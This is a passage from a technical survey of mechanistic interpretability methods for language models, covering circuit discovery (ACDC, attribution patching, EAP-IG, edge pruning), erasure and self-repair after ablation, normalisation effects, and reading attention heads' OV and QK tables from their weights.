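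- Completeness: the circuit and the model should stay close after losing the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- Minimality: every head should matter. For each head there should be some set $K$ whose removal leaves a circuit that clearly needs that head.

The circuit failed the hardest completeness test. The gap was small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or one whole class at a time. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

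All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some did so narrowly. After the other name movers and the negative heads had been removed from the circuit, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

Faithfulness alone was a poor guide to whether a circuit was complete. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Yet it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Leaving out heads that work against the answer can offset leaving out some that work towards it.

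The 87% also depends on the kind of ablation. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) replaced the rest of the model with zeros and measured accuracy instead of logit differences. On this test, circuits from earlier patching studies, including this one, did little better than chance. They argue that average activations still contain information about the input, so only zeros remove a component completely. Wang and colleagues had tried zeros and found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. Both points are fair. The 26 heads account for most of how GPT-2 small tells one name from the other when the rest of the model still carries the information that the input is a sentence of this kind, but they can't do the task alone. Even with every head in place, ablating all the MLP layers after the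 first reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

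### Searching edge by edge

The IOI search took a lot of human judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching part with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph of components and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it goes through the incoming edges one at a time:

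1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, along with all the edges already removed.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from the original ones, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges on a task where the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

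ACDC is greedy, so its result can depend on the order of the search. If two edges are redundant, it can remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. It also tends to miss components that work against the correct answer. If the metric is the logit difference, removing a negative name mover improves the score. KL divergence penalizes any change to the output, but even with this metric, Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds.

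ACDC runs one forward pass per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges, too many for ACDC to be practical.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once. It treats the model as if it were linear around the clean run, so that the effect of a patch is the change in the activation times the gradient of the output measure:

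$$\hat I(c) = \big(c(x_{\text{corr}}) - c(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial c}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, however many components there are. This can save a great deal of computation in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. They recommend using the estimates to rank components, then checking the top ones with real patches.

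DLA is closely related to this formula. If we replace $c(x_{\text{corr}})$ with zero, hold the final normalisation scale fixed and block the gradient through all later layers, the gradient is $\tilde u / s(x)$ and the estimate is exactly the component's DLA with its sign reversed. Attribution patching also includes the routes through later layers, but it treats these nonlinear routes as linear.

The approximation is especially bad for attention keys. Suppose a head attends over two positions, and the key at "Mary" gives a raw score of 10 while the other position scores 0. The softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.99995, where the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.000045. If the corrupted key lowers the score to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 12 × 0.000045, or about 0.0005. The weight actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12, so the estimate is about 1,600 times too small.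 The error grows as a head attends more strongly to one token, and an essential key can appear to have no effect.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each patched key or query and using gradients only from there on. For all keys and queries together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also describe how the estimate can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +3 and the indirect effect is −2.9, overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 3% makes the total look close to zero. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer to break the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

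These fixes address particular causes of error, but much of the error has other causes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares the curvature of individual components with the curvature of the whole network, which also includes interactions between layers. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates using only the curvature of individual components made them less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. The paper's method adds a second-order term for the whole network and, for large changes, takes several small steps.

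The estimates can also be corrected without modelling the cause of the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors for many components have the same sign. They actually patch a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

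### Edge attribution patching and integrated gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of the edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. That input is a sum of earlier outputs, so one gradient serves every edge into $v$, and a single backward pass covers all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP.

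The scores are rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP's circuits still matched those that humans had found about as well as ACDC's did, which suggests that a rough ranking is often good enough for finding circuits. EAP also can't use the KL divergence from the original predictions as its measure. That divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero.

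Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address both the flat gradients and the KL problem with integrated gradients. Instead of one gradient at the clean input, their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at $m$ points on a straight line from the corrupted input $z'$ to the clean input $z$:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

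Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. If an attention weight is saturated on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one, the line passes through a region where the slope is steep, and the average includes that slope. Five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG took about five times as much compute as EAP. On many of the tasks tested, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits, even though both shared most of their components with circuits found by real patching. Matching a known list of components therefore does not guarantee that a circuit reproduces the behaviour. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, include thirteen discovery methods in their software and recommend EAP-IG as the default.

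### Learned masks

All the methods so far score edges or components one at a time, but the effect of removing one can depend on which others are missing. Mask-based methods choose the whole circuit together. In Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, each edge from $j$ to $i$ gets a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j} \big(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j\big)$$

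where $y_j$ is the current output of component $j$ and $\tilde y_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 patches it. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the original with as few edges as possible. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1. In CodeLlama-13B this produced a circuit of 1,041 edges that answered 79% of a set of logic questions correctly, against 82% for the full model, though the search needed 32 high-end GPUs.

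The table gives the approximate cost of each method for one pair of prompts, with DLA for comparison:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DLA (one prompt only) | 1 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 2, plus 1 per component | 0 |
| Path patching | 2, plus up to 2 per path | 0 |
| ACDC | About 1 per edge | 0 |
| Attribution patching and EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 |
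| Learned masks | 1 per training step | 1 per training step |

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on 200 IOI examples using one GPU. EAP took 21 seconds, training their masks took 46 minutes, and ACDC took over five hours. Mask training time depends on the number of steps, so training with 100,000 examples and the same number of steps took 51 minutes, while EAP took more than three hours.

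Some masks apply to individual weights instead of edges. Methods that learn these masks are also interventions, although Yu and colleagues, whose own method learns masks for both weights and edges, call them "weight-based". Such a method sets some of the weights to zero, runs the altered model on prompts from the task and checks its answers, so the resulting mask depends on those prompts. Yu and colleagues describe pruning a component as "equivalent to activation patching with zero values". By contrast, analyzing the weight matrices directly, as in computing $W_U W_E$, uses no prompts and changes no weights.

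## Why direct contributions and ablation effects disagree

In real models, removing a component whose direct contribution is +1 often lowers the logit difference by much less than 1, and sometimes raises it. We might have expected a drop of 1, or a larger one if later components used its output.

A small change to the toy model produces this result. Its MLP layer has so far simply written (−2, 0, 0). Suppose the MLP gets this vector by writing minus half of head A's first coordinate, which is 4. Nothing changes in the intact run, and A's DLA is still +1.00. But once we remove A, the MLP has nothing to subtract:

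| Run | Final stream | Scale | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | (5, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.33 |
| A removed, MLP and scale held fixed | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.33 |
| A removed, MLP free, scale held fixed | (3, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.00 |
| A removed, everything free | (3, 0, 1) | 1.83 | 1.64 |

With everything else held fixed, removing A lowers the logit difference by 1.00, exactly A's DLA. But the MLP's response adds back 0.67 and the smaller scale adds another 0.64, so the full effect of removing A is to raise the logit difference by 0.31. Real models show both effects, and also a third, in which a later component takes over the removed component's function.

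### Erasure

Elhage and colleagues thought that the deletions they saw hints of might free up room in the residual stream, which many components compete for. Researchers call this memory management, or erasure. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a small model with four layers. To measure how much of an earlier output $b$ is present in a later vector $a$, they used the projection ratio:

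$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that $a$ contains all of $b$, 0 means that it contains none of $b$, and −1 means that it contains the exact negative of $b$. For the output of head 0.2, the ratio in the residual stream stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1 and fell to about 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those heads, 2.2 to 2.7, wrote in the direction opposite to head 0.2's output, and their ratios added up to a median of −0.903 over 300 prompts.

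These six heads might have written in that direction regardless of head 0.2. To check, the researchers subtracted head 0.2's output from the value inputs of the layer-2 heads and left it in place everywhere else. The queries and keys didn't change, so the heads attended to the same positions as before. Most of the erasure disappeared, which means the six heads were responding to what they read from head 0.2.

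DLA counts what a head writes and what later heads delete as separate contributions. If head 0.2's output contributes $d$ logits, the six cleaning heads together contribute about $-0.9d$ by removing it. The total is right, but most of the contribution listed for head 0.2 never reaches the output.

Dao and colleagues built four prompts to show that DLA can mislead. After "I went to university at Michigan", for example, the model's logit for "State" was 1.89 higher than its logit for "University", and head 0.2 had a sizeable DLA. But when they gave the head unrelated text of the same length, its DLA hardly changed, while the DLA of other high-scoring heads changed a lot. Head 0.2 seems to carry information about position, so it is very unlikely to be the reason the model predicts "State". The researchers chose the tokens to make DLA fail, so we can't use these prompts to estimate how common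 the problem is.

They also compared the DLA of head 0.2 with the total DLA of the six cleaning heads at about 30,000 positions in ordinary training text. The correlation was only −0.159, perhaps because the cleaning heads also do other work. They then kept only the part of each cleaning head's output that came from head 0.2 through its values:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is head 0.2's output at position $j$ after layer 2's normalisation, and the matrices belong to the cleaning head. For this part the correlation was −0.716. Perfect erasure would give a correlation and slope of −1. The measured correlation is good evidence of erasure, but only for one head in one small model.

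### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues compared DLA with ablation for every layer of a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated the DLA for the model's top answer and the drop in that answer's logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. DLA was larger for most layers and prompts, although they had expected ablation to have the larger effect because it could also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers.

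The cause was a change in later layers. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit. Wang and colleagues, who had seen backup heads take over in the IOI circuit, suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because this Chinchilla model was trained without it.

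McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to separate erasure from self-repair. An output $y = x + f$ has a component $x$, whose normal value is $u$, and a later component $f$:

- Under erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0.
- Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x$ has its normal value and $u$ when $x$ is missing, so $y$ is always $u$.

In both cases the DLA of $x$ is $u$, and removing $x$ changes nothing. We can tell them apart by $f$'s contribution in the intact run, which is $-u$ under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

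Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the part of the change in the logit that the head's own direct effect doesn't explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Head A in the toy model contributes 1, and ablating it raises the logit by 0.31, so self-repair is 0.31 − (−1) = 1.31, which is more than the head contributed.

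Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell on average by less than the head's direct effect, because the rest of the model made up for some of the loss. They saw the same in other models of various sizes. This self-repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied widely between tokens. In Pythia-410M, head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, but that effect was not a clear guide to what ablating the head would do on a particular token. On some tokens, ablating a head even improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism or simple rule could explain these results.

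Their definition also counts it as self-repair when a component stops erasing another's output. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The formula gives $0.7x$ of self-repair, although no component has taken over the first one's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. When they ablated one head of Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied between prompts. Attention heads can respond in the same way, such as those that normally suppress a word the model is about to repeat.

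Self-repair can also happen inside a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compared the effect of removing a head's two largest attention scores at once with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. It found cases on every input where the joint effect was larger, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Suppose two positions hold the same information and each has a raw score of 5, while a third scores 0. After the softmax, the first two positions together get 99.7% of the attention. If we remove one of them, the other gets 99.3% by itself, so the head's output barely changes. Each position therefore looks unimportant when removed alone, even though removing both has a larger effect.

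### How normalisation amplifies what is left

Even when no later component responds, ablation changes the final normalisation scale. Let $\ell$ be the original logit, $d$ the DLA of the component we remove, and $S$ and $S'$ the scales before and after. Removing the component takes $d$ out of the sum, and dividing by $S'$ instead of $S$ multiplies the rest by $S/S'$:

$$\ell' = \frac{S}{S'}(\ell - d)$$

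The change in the logit is therefore

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\ell \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\, d$$

If $S'$ is smaller than $S$, the first term scales up the whole existing logit, which is usually much larger than any single component's contribution, so even a tiny change in scale can matter. With a logit difference of 10 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term adds 0.2, which is 40% of the contribution of a head that adds 0.5.

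For a positive logit, removing the component lowers the score only if

$$\frac{d}{\ell} > 1 - \frac{S'}{S}$$

Removing a component lowers the score only if the component supplies a larger fraction of the logit than the fraction by which its removal shrinks the scale. Removing head A from the original toy model lowered the score by only 0.11 because the head supplies 75% of the logit difference and its removal shrinks the scale by 73%. When the MLP's output changes in response to the removal, the net loss is only 25% of the logit difference but the scale shrinks by 39%, so the score rises.

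The scale usually shrinks. When a head strongly boosts the right word, other components probably do too, so its output points partly in the same direction as the residual stream, and removing it shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

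They estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. This figure is rough because the share on a single token was often extreme, so they limited each share to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They point out that the same average could arise if normalisation outweighed the direct effect in 30% of cases and did nothing in the rest. Elsewhere they call the figure a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect.

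Removing LayerNorm makes DLA exact, but Baroni and colleagues found that it did not make attribution patching more accurate. The errors of attribution patching must therefore come mostly from the other non-linear steps.

### Is self-repair a reaction to damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components involved in self-repair already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. On this account, the term "self-repair" is misleading because it suggests that these components start to act in response to the loss.

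They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers didn't delete these core neurons but moved their activations step by step from their value on a statement ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later neuron or other direction in the weights, $r$, contributed to the verdict. Its contribution followed a straight line:

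$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The researchers call these 52 directions counterweights because they oppose the core neurons, and do so less as the core signal weakens.

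Setting a neuron's activation to zero corresponds to a different value of $\lambda$ for each prompt, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. The slopes also tended to be steeper when a core neuron's output weights more closely matched the later direction's input weights (correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model), so the weights alone give some idea of which components will respond. But the study covers one task, and the researchers picked directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

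Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked. This is compatible with the 30% estimate, because swapping an activation for its opposite doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream as much as removing a head does.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different responses separately on the IOI task. They removed heads that copy the right name and wrote the resulting loss as

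$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the DLA of the removed heads and $H$ is the actual drop in the logit difference. $R$ is the amount regained because suppressing heads suppress less, $B$ is the change in all other components' contributions, and $N$ is the effect of the new normalisation scale. For head A in the toy model, $D$ is 1, the MLP's response is 0.67 and $N$ is 0.64, so $H = 1 - 0.67 - 0.64 = -0.31$. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model regained 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and about 0.14 from normalisation.

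Larger models regained less of the logit difference after ablation. Removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits raised the logit difference by about 0.05 in Pythia-410M but lowered it by 0.38 in Pythia-12B. One reason is that suppression in the intact model equalled about 25% of the logit difference in the smaller model but only 5% in the larger one, so ablation had less suppression to remove. On this task, ablation therefore understates the heads' direct contributions much more in a small model than in a large one. This may not hold for other tasks, since McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model when they ablated whole layers on factual recall.

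Self-repair can also occur when heads are degraded but still running. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Nobody knows why training produces these responses. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, so the model benefits if others can fill in. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each refine the current prediction, so a later head does a job only if earlier components haven't already done it. In GPT-2 Medium, they found a head that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. However, the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, so this idea can't explain every kind of head.

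### Which measure to believe

DLA calculates exactly how much each component directly added to the logit difference in a particular run. Head A added 1.00 in this run, but it is a mistake to infer that the logit difference would be 1.00 lower without A.

Ablation measures the effect of removing a component, so its result describes an altered model. In the toy model, A is one of the two components that produce the answer "Mary", but its total effect would suggest that it works against that answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The documented backup heads had increased their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the name movers do little in the intact model.

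Ablation scores also depend on the state of everything else. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect of a component is the sum of its denoising effect and an interaction term. With $Y_{cc}$ as the output of the clean run, $Y_{rr}$ as that of the corrupted run, and the first letter standing for the component's state and the second for the rest of the model's, the equation is

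$$\underbrace{Y_{cc} - Y_{rc}}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y_{cr} - Y_{rr}}_{\text{denoising}} + \underbrace{Y_{cc} - Y_{cr} - Y_{rc} + Y_{rr}}_{\text{interaction}}$$

Backup heads matter less when the rest of the model is working, so their interaction term is negative and their noising scores are low. Denoising scores miss other heads, because those that detect a repeated name score almost zero. The two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word. On IOI with three unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Ablating more heads doesn't always have a larger effect. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by less than ablating just the 26 in the IOI circuit.

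Ablation is still useful for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and the most important components have much larger effects than the rest, so partial repair usually won't hide them. The search is more likely to miss components whose effects are near the cut-off and those whose loss the model repairs completely.

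### Practical checks

When a component in an early layer has a suspiciously high DLA, we can trace how much of its output later heads remove and subtract that from its score. With the attention weights and normalisation held fixed, the formula that Dao and colleagues used gives the part of a later head's output that came from the early component. Adding the DLA of this part to the component's own DLA gives a net figure. In the toy model, adding the MLP's −0.67 to head A's DLA gives 0.33, which is also the drop caused by removing A at a fixed scale. MLP layers in real models aren't linear, so they require a second run or an approximation. An even simpler test is to run the head on unrelated text, because a contribution that doesn't change can't depend on the prompt's content.

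When DLA and ablation disagree, it helps to ablate the component several times and let more of the model respond each time:

1. Hold all later components and the normalisation scale at their original values. The drop should match the component's DLA, apart from anything that the replacement output contributes.
2. Let the later components respond, but keep the scale fixed.
3. Let the scale change too.

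Holding only selected heads fixed can show which ones cause the repair. Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from Pythia-410M, and the output did not fall. When they held the backup heads fixed, it fell by 0.08, and when they also held the suppressing heads fixed, it fell by 0.73. The same test on Pythia-12B gave a drop of 1.02, more than the 0.85 they had removed, so holding heads fixed can also disturb the computation in other ways. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing outputs with zeros, which tends to change the scale most.

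Finding a backup head that is inactive in the intact run requires a different test. Gong and colleagues remove a known set of components and measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. In the IOI circuit, this increase ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the figure to 98%, so the change in scale did not explain the backup heads' high ranking. The method requires two extra runs per head and prior knowledge of the main components.

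## Reading what an attention head does from its weights

DLA, patching and ablation show that the name movers in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" in sentences about gifts, but they don't show what the same heads would do in a list of cities or a line of code. We can work out how a head would treat any token in the vocabulary by multiplying its weight matrices together.

### From matrices to tables of tokens

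The raw attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is a dot product of a query and a key. Leaving out the division by the square root of the head's dimension, it is

$$(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the attention scores only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. Position $j$ adds $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the head's output at $i$, so $W_O$ and $W_V$ also affect that output only through their product, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If we doubled $W_V$ and halved $W_O$, every value vector would change but the head's output would not. In GPT-2 small, both products are 768-by-768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64, the head's dimension.

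Elhage and colleagues turned these products into tables of tokens using small models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. Let $t_i$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that the starting vector is $W_E t_i$. If we leave out normalisation and position, the logits at position $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\; t_j$$

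The first term is the direct path, and every head adds one term of its own. This is path expansion: multiplying out the layers gives a sum with one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits. The attention weights come from the tokens too:

$$A^h_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{t_i^{\top}\, W_E^{\top} W^h_{QK} W_E\, t_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The OV table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, and the QK table, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, each have one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The OV table's column for "Paris" lists how much the head would change each token's logit if it gave "Paris" all its attention. If the attention weight is 0.4, the head adds 40% of that column. The QK table's row for a token lists how strongly the head would match that token with each possible earlier token.

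### Skip-trigrams

Together, the two tables give patterns of three tokens. The head attends from the present token back to a source token, which changes the score of an output token. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams because any amount of text can come between the source and the present token. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the present token is "K", the head raises the score of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams complete names that the tokenizer splits when no space comes before them. If " Ralph" appeared earlier and the present token is "R", the head attends to " Ralph" and raises the score of "alph".

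The OV table doesn't depend on the present token, and this forces some errors. Suppose a head's OV column for "keep" adds 4 to both "mind" and "bay", so as to help with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If the head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.75 from "in" and 0.25 from "at", it adds the following amounts:

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 3 | 3 |
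| keep … at | 1 | 1 |

The attention weight changes how much the head boosts "mind" and "bay" but not the ratio between the two boosts, so the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". A second head could separate the two phrases, and the direct path could offset some of the error by lowering the score of "bay" after every "in". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their one-layer models. They had not yet checked how much these errors hurt the models' performance, or whether larger models still make them.

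Each head has two of these tables, and each table is as large as $W_U W_E$, with about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries, but these can mislead. Adding the same constant to a whole row of the QK table leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a score of 6 in one row needn't mean more attention than a score of 3 in another. A small entry is also ambiguous, since it may be small only because another head already handles that pattern. They compare their understanding of the one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database, because they understand how the model works but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

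### Testing whether a head copies

Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the score of the token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect this without reading the OV table's billions of entries. An eigenvector $v$ of the OV table $M$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$ and represents a weighted group of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the group raises the scores of that same group. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, such as positive for plural words and negative for singular ones. Attending to tokens on one side then raises that side's scores and lowers the other's.

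The full table's eigenvalues can be computed without building it, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ therefore has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive eigenvalues, which matched what the researchers saw in the tables.

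Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, as a vocabulary of two tokens can show:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (3, 2) and (1, 1), are far from perpendicular. The first token is $(3, 2) - 2\,(1, 1)$, and $M$ doubles the second part, giving $(3, 2) - 4\,(1, 1) = (-1, -2)$.

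The diagonal of the table is a more direct test because it shows each token's effect on its own score. Here its entries are −1 and 4. The diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average. We can also count how often a token raises its own score more than it raises almost any other token's.

Wang and colleagues used this kind of count to test the name movers in the IOI circuit. They took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$, and applied the final normalisation and unembedding. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of $W_{OV}$ and got a score of 98%, compared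 with 12% for an average head. The test isn't purely a reading of weights, because the names came from real sentences, but it assumes that the head attends only to the name.

The same count works for relations other than copying. *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* reports that the best head in Pythia-1B scores a word's antonym above all the other words tested in a little over 60% of cases. Some heads fit neither kind of test well. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of a particular word, which is copying in a looser sense.

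### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used these tables to explain head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. They call it L10H7 and propose that it does the same thing in all kinds of text: if earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and the head suppresses it, which helps the model predict "war".

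A head in layer 10 doesn't read raw embeddings, so the researchers needed a better estimate of the vector at a source token. They used the first MLP layer's output for that token alone, with the preceding attention layer ablated, and wrote it as $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and earlier circuit studies had found that later heads often identify a token from the first MLP layer's output instead of its raw embedding. The raw embedding seems unnecessary after that layer. When the researchers subtracted it from the residual stream there, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The best substitute may differ between heads. *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, a study of head 1.5 in GPT-2, uses the sum of the raw embedding and the MLP output.

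For head 10.7, the OV table becomes

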